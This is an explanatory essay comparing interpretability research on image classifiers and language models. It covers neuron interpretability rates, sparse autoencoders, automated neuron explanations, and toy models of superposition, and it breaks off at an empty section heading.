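# How interpretability findings in image models compare with findings in language models

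## Image networks, language models and the vocabulary of interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what computation it performs. Researchers first did this in detail on networks that classify photographs. From about 2021, much of the work shifted to language models, the networks behind chatbots, and researchers brought the main ideas with them: single units can have meanings, small groups of connected units carry out recognisable steps, and different networks end up with similar parts. Some of these ideas held up better than others on text. Understanding why requires comparing three kinds of network: a convolutional image classifier, a transformer language model, and a vision transformer, which takes images but has nearly the same design as a language model.

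All three turn their input into lists of numbers, called activations, and pass them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new activations by multiplying earlier ones by weights, which are numbers set during training, and usually applying a simple nonlinear function.

### One image through InceptionV1

Interpretability researchers have examined InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, more closely by hand than any other image network. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues presented it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) as their entry to that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs assign one of 1,000 labels to each photograph.

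The input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 64 filters, each a small block of weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels. The network multiplies a filter's weights with the piece of image underneath, adds up the products, moves the filter two pixels along and repeats. "Convolutional" means that the filter's weights stay the same as it moves across the image. Each filter produces a map with high numbers wherever its pattern occurs, so the first layer produces 64 maps, each 112 by 112. Each map is called a channel, and a place on the grid is called a position. A function called ReLU then sets every negative number to zero.

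Later layers do the same to the maps. Between some of them, a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, which halves each side of the grid. The grid shrinks from 112 positions a side to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while the channels grow from 64 to 1,024. Most of the network consists of nine "Inception modules", in which filters of different sizes run side by side and the network stacks their outputs. The modules are named 3a to 5b, so papers write "4e:55" for channel 55 of module 4e. At the end, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over the whole grid, which discards the remaining information about location, and computes a score for each label from those averages. The weight counts that Szegedy and colleagues give for each layer add up to about 6.8 million.

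### One sentence through a language model

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A report about the Impressionists". The next word may well be "has" but should not be "have", because the subject is the singular "report", even though the plural "Impressionists" comes last.

A language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each token is a position in a line, rather than in a grid as in an image network. The model then keeps a running sum at each position, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back to it. The stream has the same number of positions and the same width at the last layer as at the first. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and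 colleagues, 2021) says this width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. It has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds to the stream at each position a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. For example, a head could carry the information that "report" is singular to the end of the phrase. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The middle stage is typically four times as wide as the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary,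 and the scores into probabilities. It is trained only to give a high probability to the token that actually came next.

### One image through a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, kept the transformer almost unchanged but changed its input. They cut the image into square patches, typically of 16 by 16 pixels. An image the size of InceptionV1's input gives 14 by 14, or 196, patches. The model flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies it by a matrix and treats the result as a token. It adds a learned vector for the patch's position, since otherwise it would have no record of the order. An extra token with no image content, the class token, goes in front, and the model computes the label scores from this token's residual stream after the last layer. The smallest version, ViT-Base, has 12 layers, a residual stream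 768 wide, 3,072 units in the middle of each MLP layer and 86 million weights. Apart from the input and output, the remaining difference from the usual language model is that each patch can use information from every other patch, while a language model's token can use only itself and earlier tokens.

Convolution builds in two assumptions about images: neighbouring pixels belong together (locality), and a pattern is the same wherever it appears, so shifting the image shifts the feature maps with it (translation equivariance). A vision transformer has to learn most of this from data. At the start of training, its position vectors carry no information about which patches are adjacent. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, with 1.3 million images and without strong regularization, their models scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size.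 With 14 million to 300 million images the deficit disappeared, and the largest models beat the best convolutional ones on most tests. A strong vision transformer has often been trained on far more images than InceptionV1, so differences between their internals may not be due to architecture alone.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's snout or a plural subject. More precise definitions differ. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, treat a feature as a single number that depends on the input, and in practice as a direction in a layer's activations. A direction assigns a weight to each activation, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the feature is present. The simplest direction puts all the weight on one unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models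 of Superposition*, say they are not confident in any definition, but they lean towards calling something a feature if a sufficiently large network would give it a unit of its own.

Whether it makes sense to study a single unit depends on the architecture. If two layers multiply the input x by one matrix and then another, the output is xW₁W₂. Rotating the intermediate values with a matrix O and undoing the rotation in the next step gives the same output, since xW₁O·O⁻¹W₂ = xW₁W₂. The intermediate coordinates can therefore change without affecting what the network does, so there is no reason to expect them to be more meaningful than any other directions. With a ReLU between the layers, the rotation can no longer be undone this way, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. These coordinates form a privileged basis, and a "neuron" in the strict sense is one of them. In a convolutional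 network, a neuron is one channel, since all positions share the same filter, though some authors also use the word for a channel at a single position.

InceptionV1 applies ReLU after every convolution, so it has neurons nearly everywhere, while a transformer has them only in the middle of its MLP layers. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) lists the token embeddings, the residual stream and the attention vectors as places without a privileged basis. A comparison of "neurons in image models" with "neurons in language models" therefore covers almost all of the first network but only part of the second.

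A privileged basis allows neurons to line up with features but doesn't guarantee that they will. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for something the three have in common and concluded that there was nothing, and that the unit detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic.

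Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemanticity, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. Features then share neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many features. The overlap causes some interference, which stays small if the features seldom occur together. Polysemanticity is what researchers observe and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause, though many people confuse the two. A layer with ten features and ten neurons could also look polysemantic without superposition, if the ten directions were not aligned with individual neurons.

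If superposition is right, looking at neurons one at a time is the wrong way to find the directions, and researchers need another. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the first network's activations. It is trained to rebuild each set of activations as a sum of only a few dictionary entries. Researchers hope that the entries are features, but the training objective doesn't measure meaning, so they have to check afterwards whether the entries are meaningful.

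### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a small set of units and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable part of a network's computation. In InceptionV1, the units are neurons or directions, and the connections are weights that researchers can inspect directly. In language models, the units are often attention heads.

Besides reading weights, researchers can find a circuit by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation replaces an activation with something uninformative, usually its average over many inputs. If the output changes, it depended on that activation. Patching replaces the activation with the value it had on a different input. For example, a researcher could run the model on the phrase about the report and on a second version with "reports". If copying one head's output from the plural run into the singular run makes the model give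 "have" a higher probability than "has", that head carries information about grammatical number, at least in this sentence.

Faithfulness is a score for a whole proposed circuit. For example, a researcher might claim that five attention heads account for a model's choice of "has" over "have". To test this, they ablate everything outside those heads and measure how much of the model's preference for "has" remains. If most of it remains, the circuit is faithful to the model on that task.

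### From Distill to transformers

The work on InceptionV1 appeared mostly in Distill, an online journal with interactive figures. *Feature Visualization* (November 2017) used optimization to make pictures of what excites each channel in the network. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announced a follow-up on how those neurons connect to the network's decisions. In March 2020 a group at OpenAI began the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that ran into 2021. The group planned to go through InceptionV1's neurons, around 10,000 by Distill's count, one by one. *Zoom In*, the opening essay, presented three claims as speculative. The first was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can study both features and circuits rigorously. The third,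 universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues supported the first two with worked examples, including neurons that detect curves, for which they offered seven separate lines of evidence. They called their evidence for universality anecdotal. It consisted of two kinds of simple detector that turned up in AlexNet, VGG19, a ResNet and a few other networks, all of them convolutional networks for images.

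In December 2021 a group at Anthropic that included Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, started over with language models. Elhage and colleagues first studied transformers of at most two layers, without MLP layers, which they left out partly because they had made little progress in understanding them. Papers on larger models followed in 2022 on the group's website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In one of them, *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues described polysemanticity as especially severe in language models and the MLP layers as a major obstacle. So the group had the most trouble with the MLP layers, which contain neurons and are the part of a transformer most like a layer of InceptionV1. By 2024 sparse autoencoders were standard enough for Ferrando and colleagues to include them in their primer.

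### What changes between the two fields

A simple grid shows that the history of interpretability research doesn't yet support the conclusion that text is harder to interpret than images.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | InceptionV1 and similar classifiers, the subject of the Distill work | Such networks exist, but interpretability researchers have given them little attention |
| Attention | Vision transformers, with a smaller and later literature | Language models, the main subject since 2021 |

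The two most studied combinations are convolutional networks trained on images and transformers trained on text. They differ in both data and architecture, so a difference in findings could come from either. Vision transformers help separate the two because they are trained on images, like InceptionV1, and share an architecture with language models. Convolutional networks trained on text would offer a second check, but there is almost no interpretability research on them.

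Even a full grid would leave other differences mixed together, including the training objective. An ImageNet classifier has to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people chose, over a hundred of them dog breeds, so we would expect it to have units for dogs' heads. A language model has to predict whatever comes next in any text. These objectives aren't tied to the kind of data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mention image GPT, an earlier transformer that learned to generate images pixel by pixel, without labels. But the classic comparisons are between a classifier and a next-token predictor.

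Image networks and language models also differ in size. InceptionV1 has 6.8 million weights, while by 2020 the largest language models had more than 100 billion, over ten thousand times as many. Examining every neuron is a sensible plan for InceptionV1 but not for models that large.

Researchers also measured different things. The evidence that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors includes drawings of synthetic curves, rotated photographs, and a set of hand-written weights that reproduces much of the behaviour. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues counted how often a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for what a neuron in their language models responds to. That is a reasonable way to compare language models with one another. But comparing the result with a judgement that Olah and colleagues reached after thousands of hours studying individual neurons could produce a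 gap between images and text even if the networks were equally easy to understand.

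## How often a single neuron has a clear meaning in each kind of network

The best evidence that a single neuron can have a clear meaning comes from ten neurons in module 3b of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels and prefers a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues gave seven reasons to think that these neurons detect curves. Images optimized to excite them show curves. The ImageNet photographs that excite them most contain curves at the expected angle. The neurons respond to simple drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When a researcher gradually rotates a photograph, one detector stops responding and the detector for the next angle starts. The other three reasons come from the weights. Those leading into these neurons implement a procedure for finding curves, later neurons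 use the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals, and hand-written weights reproduce much of the detectors' behaviour.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly could still misrepresent what it does the rest of the time. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied one of the ten, 3b:379, across its whole range of activations. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images with no curve. Strong activations corresponded to curves. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it had no curve that Cammarata had noticed, though the group found faint curves in some of them by tracing what had activated the neuron. Weighted by how much each level of activation adds to the neuron's average output,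 curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The group attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawing could change the activation by several standard deviations.

Some neurons in image models have a clear meaning, but this doesn't tell us how common they are. Cammarata and colleagues chose to study curves partly because artificial curves are easy to draw, and they spent months on a family of neurons that they had expected to take a week. InceptionV1 also contains unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues believed that understandable neurons were typical, but they gave no count, and their claim also covered directions made up of several neurons.

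### Counting concepts in image networks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built a faster test. They used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the regions labelled with each concept, such as "cat" or "wheel". The score for each concept is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together, known as intersection over union. If a neuron's best score is above 0.04, it counts as a detector for the concept with that score.

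This threshold is low. If the neuron's regions and the concept's regions have the same total area, they need to share only about 8% of it. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because a neuron's map is coarser than the labels. Even the bus and airplane detectors that the group singled out as especially good score only a little above 0.25. But the method keeps only the best label for each neuron, so a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can still pass. A neuron with a clear meaning can also fail if that meaning isn't on the list of concepts. Bau and colleagues found that moving the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

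Crowd workers also assessed neurons in AlexNet, an older convolutional classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they saw 15 image patches that strongly activated it and judged whether a short phrase, written earlier by other people, described most of the patches. By this test, 194 of the 256 neurons (76%) in the last convolutional layer were interpretable, compared with 126 of 256 (49%) in the second layer and 64% across all five layers. When raters judged Network Dissection's own labels for the interpretable neurons, they accepted 71% in the last layer but only 37% in the first, where the method's list of labels has few suitable words for what the neurons detect.

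Bau and colleagues tested whether arbitrary directions in a layer match concepts as often as single neurons do. They randomly rotated the last convolutional layer's activations, which mixes all 256 neurons without losing information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so concepts in this network line up with neurons much more often than with arbitrary directions.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) ranked five architectures by the number of distinct concepts in their last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. This suggests clear neurons become more common as image networks get deeper and better, but the layers also differ in width. VGG comes first if we divide the number of concepts by the number of neurons. Tripling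 the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer also raised its number of concepts, with almost no change in accuracy. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides over 130,000 human responses about units in image networks.

The training objective had a large effect on what neurons detected. Zhou and colleagues compared networks with AlexNet's design trained on different tasks. Those trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. Classifiers and next-token predictors also have different training objectives, which is a reason for caution when comparing their neurons.

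More recent measures don't need a person to judge every neuron. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score for each unit of an image network, and these scores correlate well with human measurements. They also rank whole networks in the same order as people's responses did, according to the paper's interactive companion, the Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separates two properties that a single score can blur. Clarity is how easy it is to see a common theme in a unit's examples, and polysemanticity is whether the examples contain several distinct meanings.

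### Quick ratings of language-model neurons

The best-known percentages for text come from an experiment that compared two designs of language model. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with one called SoLU, which multiplies each activation by its softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, and the largest numbers get most of the total. SoLU leaves a feature nearly unchanged if it activates only one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks each activation to a quarter if the feature is spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1). The hope was that training would then push features onto single neurons.

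Three of the authors rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They had one or two minutes per neuron to read about 20 passages in which it was highly active, with the activations highlighted. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. Among models with up to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of neurons interpretable in the ordinary ones and about 60% in the SoLU ones.

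At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%. With only 60 neurons in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggested that larger models may have neurons for more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in two minutes. One rater passed about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the other two about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to overlook small activations.

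The SoLU result may overstate how many neurons have a clear meaning. SoLU on its own made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activations, restored the performance, but it also enlarges patterns that SoLU has just shrunk, so features spread across many neurons could still get through. One author studied a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common afterwards. He did this informally and knew which examples were which, but it is what we'd expect if LayerNorm was letting hidden features back in. The raters had judged the activations from before LayerNorm, where those features are hardest to see.

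Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron's strongest activations show only whether it has one meaning when it is highly active. They had hoped that this would reliably indicate whether it also has one meaning at lower activations, but further experiments made that look less likely.

For some neurons in these models, the evidence of a clear meaning goes beyond a quick rating. In a one-layer SoLU model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that is active on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A one-layer model has only the output step after the MLP layer, so they could read from the weights which tokens the neuron makes more likely. It makes fragments of random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. Both the neuron's input and its effect therefore point to one meaning. This is good evidence, similar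 in kind to the evidence for curve detectors, though they didn't test the neuron nearly as thoroughly.

### Explanations written by language models

Examining neurons by hand, at two minutes each, is too slow for a large language model. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. To score an explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages, some that activate the neuron strongly and some drawn at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so perfect predictions would score 1 and predictions unrelated to the neuron would score about 0.

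In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160 on 400 of these neurons, while a rule that ignores the explanations scored 0.227. OpenAI's files list the most strongly activating passages first, so the rule predicts activity throughout the first five passages and none elsewhere. Chen picked this rule after seeing the data, which inflates its score somewhat. Still, the result shows that a predictor can get a good part of the score by knowing which passages are active, without knowing anything about which words matter.

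A score of 0.160 also has several possible causes. The neuron may have no single meaning. The score could also reflect an error by GPT-4 rather than a property of GPT-2, since GPT-4 may have missed the neuron's meaning, or written a good explanation but predicted the neuron's activations poorly from it.

EleutherAI's Delphi, a newer system, gives a model an easier task: determining whether a passage contains what an explanation describes, or whether some marked words in the passage fit the explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts Delphi's cost at about 1/150 the cost of OpenAI's method. Researchers mostly apply Delphi to the dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders learn, rather than to neurons.

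Chen found shortcuts here too. On Neuronpedia, a website that stores such results, most positive examples for a GPT-2 autoencoder have the strongest activation exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle word has a mark gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 dictionary entries, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had used the explanations. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on positive and negative examples, so guessing gives 0.5.) Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code. However, a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, and it doesn't depend on the least certain part of the reconstruction.

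The explanations do carry some information, however. Chen also cut passages from ordinary text at random places, so that position was uninformative. On these passages, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, over 49 dictionary entries, so almost all of the score must come from the explanations. This is better evidence than a higher score on passages where a trivial rule does just as well.

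### Whether the same neurons form again

If training keeps producing the same neuron, it is probably not an accident of one network. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that the same features and even the same circuits form in networks with different architectures and training data. In several convolutional networks, Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other. The same detectors formed in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet.

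Both come from early layers, and Olah and colleagues said that more complex detectors might behave differently. They also pointed out a problem with counting matches by looking for neurons in two networks whose activations correlate. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would correlate well on ordinary photographs even though they are different features.

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different random starting weights and got similar numbers of detectors each time, though the networks could have detected different concepts. They also took a network trained on ImageNet and continued its training on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of 256 neurons kept their concept, while some dog detectors turned into detectors for horses and cows. Because these neurons had already been trained on ImageNet, this result is stronger evidence about whether neurons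 keep their concepts during further training than about whether the same detectors would form again from random weights.

Elhage and colleagues informally observed that their language models had neurons for famous people and geographic regions, much like neurons other researchers had found in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They also saw neurons split as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for hexadecimal numbers (which use the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F), while a larger model had separate neurons for particular characters. If this is common, counting one-to-one matches between neurons would make language models of different sizes look less alike than they are.

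### Why the percentages don't line up

| Study | Network | Judge | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | Crowd workers | A phrase fits most of 15 image patches | 76% of 256 neurons |
| Elhage and colleagues | Language models of 1 to 40 layers | Three of the authors | One rule, found in 1–2 minutes, explains at least 80% of the strongest activations | About 35% of ordinary neurons, 60% with SoLU |
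| Chen, on OpenAI's explanations | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | No cutoff; correlation of predicted and actual activations | 0.160 on 400 neurons |

The first two rows, 76% for images and 35% for text, aren't directly comparable. The 76% is for AlexNet's best layer, and its second layer got only 49%. The crowd workers rating image neurons checked a phrase that someone else had already found, while Elhage and colleagues had two minutes to find their own. The required fit was "most" for images and 80% for text. The language-model raters also differed by about 20 percentage points on ordinary neurons, nearly as much as the whole effect of SoLU. I don't think anyone could say how much of the gap would remain after correcting for these differences.

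The choice of examples matters just as much. Neuron 3b:379 would easily pass the 80% rule on its strongest activations. But curves and imperfect curves account for only 55% of its average output over its whole range, so the best-studied neuron in the field could fail a similar rule there. Conversely, Network Dissection could count unit 4e:55 as a "cat" detector even though it also responds to the fronts of cars.

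*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret help represent interpretable features.

A common measure would first need a sample of neurons chosen at random from every depth, with examples from their whole range of activation, including inputs that leave them inactive. The judge could then predict how active a neuron will be on new images or new text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as the rate of correct predictions with it minus the rate without it. The subtraction matters because some predictions are easy without any explanation, as Chen's rules show. A shuffled explanation should also score close to zero.

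The same survey recommends checking whether different people interpret an explanation the same way, with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each pass 35% of neurons at random, they will agree on about 55% of all neurons (0.35² + 0.65²), but kappa will be zero.

Deciding what counts as one concept is harder. Network Dissection uses a fixed list, in which left and right legs are one concept. Elhage and colleagues accepted concepts as narrow as a single word and as broad as everything to do with music. Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probing, from 2023, is closer to Network Dissection because it starts with a chosen property of text and looks for a few neurons that predict it. A neuron more easily counts as having a clear meaning when concepts are broader, and there's no obvious way to decide which category of text is as broad as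 "dog" is for photographs.

Bau and colleagues' rotation would avoid part of this problem. The same judges could use the same standard to rate a network's neurons and an equal number of random directions from the same layer. A generous standard would raise both rates, so the difference between them would be fairer to compare across images and text than either rate alone.

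## Superposition as the explanation, and how well it fits both kinds of network

Superposition could explain why neurons in a language model are harder to understand than neurons in an image classifier, even if people judged both the same way. The argument has four premises. First, features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Second, there are more useful features than neurons. Third, overlap between two features' directions causes a network few errors if the features rarely occur together. Fourth, text has more rare features than the early layers of an image network have to handle. Without the fourth premise, we would expect superposition in both kinds of network but no particular difference between them.

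### A network with too few dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tried the argument out on networks so small that they could decide for themselves what the features were. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

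h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. To recover feature i, the network takes the dot product of h and Wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart, for example, floppy ears would be very important.

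Without the ReLU, superposition would never be worthwhile. The loss would then behave like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum grows whenever two directions overlap, whether positively or negatively. The best solution is to give the m most important features perpendicular directions and ignore the rest. With the ReLU, however, a negative overlap does no harm when only one feature is present, because the false signal is below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias can also push the false signals from small positive overlaps below zero, so that the ReLU removes them too.

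Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind on five features of unequal importance, with only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

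### Working through the pentagon

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, each overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours (the cosine of 72 degrees) and by −0.81 with the other two (the cosine of 144 degrees). If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 brings the two false positives to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values, so only feature 1 is left.

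Feature 1 comes out as 0.69, though, because the bias lowers the true signal too. Making the directions longer fixes this. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 comes out as 1 and the others as 0. Elhage and colleagues found the same combination of a negative bias and compensating weights in their trained networks. The correction isn't perfect, since a feature present at half strength would come out as 0.28 instead of 0.5.

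Two features present at once can cause a bigger problem. If features 1 and 3 are both present in the version with unit vectors, each reduces the other's signal from 1 to 0.19, and the bias then removes both. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 from each and survives the bias, so the network outputs only a feature that wasn't present. Neighbouring features don't cause this problem. If features 1 and 2 are present, they reinforce each other and the output is exactly right. This helps explain why, when some features tended to occur together, Elhage and colleagues found that their networks gave those features perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise placed them side by side.

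Whether the pentagon is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present with probability 0.5, a feature that is present coincides with at least one of the other four 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If the probability is 0.01, this happens only 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴). The table below compares the average squared error of the pentagon with the longer directions to that of using the two dimensions to store two features perfectly and always outputting the average for the other three. It assumes that all five features are equally important and that each has the value 1 whenever it is present.

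| Probability of each feature | Chance that another accompanies it | Error with two features stored | Error with the pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

For common features the pentagon has twice the error of the simpler solution. For rare ones it has less than a twentieth.

Real layers have far more room for features than the toy network. In m dimensions, at most m directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. The toy network supports the premise that rare features can overlap with little interference. It doesn't show whether real features are rare or outnumber neurons, because Elhage and colleagues built both assumptions into the data. They thought the geometric shapes might be specific to toy networks but were more confident that superposition itself would occur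 in real ones.

### The pull towards single neurons

This toy network has no privileged basis, since rotating the whole pentagon would change nothing. The neurons in InceptionV1 and in a transformer's MLP layers do form a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons.

To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features, which could now be negative. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A neuron that receives two features applies the ReLU to their sum, so when one feature is 1 and the other is −1, it outputs zero and both values are lost. Giving each feature its own pair of neurons prevents this error, but the network had only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features.

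How the network used its neurons depended on how sparse the features were. When features were present at least 30% of the time, each neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons had begun to respond to more than one. At 3%, a small number of neurons handled a mixture of the less important features, while the rest still had one each. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The nonlinearity favours giving a feature its own neurons, but the network has too few neurons to do this for every feature. Sharing neurons causes fewer mistakes as features become rarer, so the network shares more.

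Many neurons at the intermediate levels had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Nearly all of their strongest activations would come from the main feature, while weaker activations would come from a mixture of features. This resembles what Elhage's group had found in SoLU language models.

### Whether text really has rarer features

The toy results imply that if two networks have similar nonlinearities and similar numbers of neurons, the one with more and rarer features should have more polysemantic neurons. This explains the difference between image and language models only if text has rarer features than images.

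Elhage and colleagues argue for this by pointing out that language models have learned facts about people who are only slightly famous, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. This estimate is plausible, but it covers only one type of feature and doesn't measure how rare features in text are in general.

ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so a feature specific to one breed of dog would appear in about one picture in a thousand. Curves are much more common, and the curve neuron 3b:379 is active, at least weakly, in 11% of cases. An obscure name in text could easily be rarer than either. But this difference has a lot to do with how people built the datasets. ImageNet's makers collected many pictures for every label, however uncommon the animal or object, while ordinary text rarely mentions people whom few write about. An image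 network trained on uncurated photographs might also encounter very rare features, so how rare features are may depend on how the training data was collected rather than on whether it consists of images or text.

Differences between layers provide some indirect evidence about superposition. In InceptionV1, the proportion of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers detect more specific things, which occur less often. A floppy ear, for example, is rarer than an edge. In language models the trend seems to be the opposite. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, summarises experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers represented many features in superposition, while middle layers had dedicated neurons for some high-level features.

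Those experiments come from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the sparse-probing study. Its explanation is that early layers have to join tokens into meaningful units, such as "social security", which means something that neither word means alone. A model would benefit from recognising a huge number of such phrases, each of them rare. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to "social security" but also to many other inputs, in some cases more strongly. A weighted sum of several of these neurons can identify the phrase, though no single one does. They also multiplied each neuron's bias by the size of its input weights and found that early layers differed strikingly from later ones, as they expected from their account of superposition.

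So rarity could explain why polysemanticity increases with depth in InceptionV1 and decreases with depth in language models, since the rare features come late in one and early in the other. This explanation would be more convincing if someone had measured how rare the features in each layer were before looking at the neurons. Because it can accommodate either trend, finding both doesn't give it much support. Not all image networks follow InceptionV1's trend, either. Crowd workers found AlexNet's last convolutional layer much easier to interpret than its second.

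One way to measure rarity would be to train a sparse autoencoder on each network and count how often its dictionary entries are active, but this would be partly circular because the training penalises activity and so makes the entries active less often. Counting how often labelled properties occur in images and text would avoid this, but it would cover only the properties people had thought to label, and very rare ones are the most likely to be missing.

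### Looking for more features than neurons

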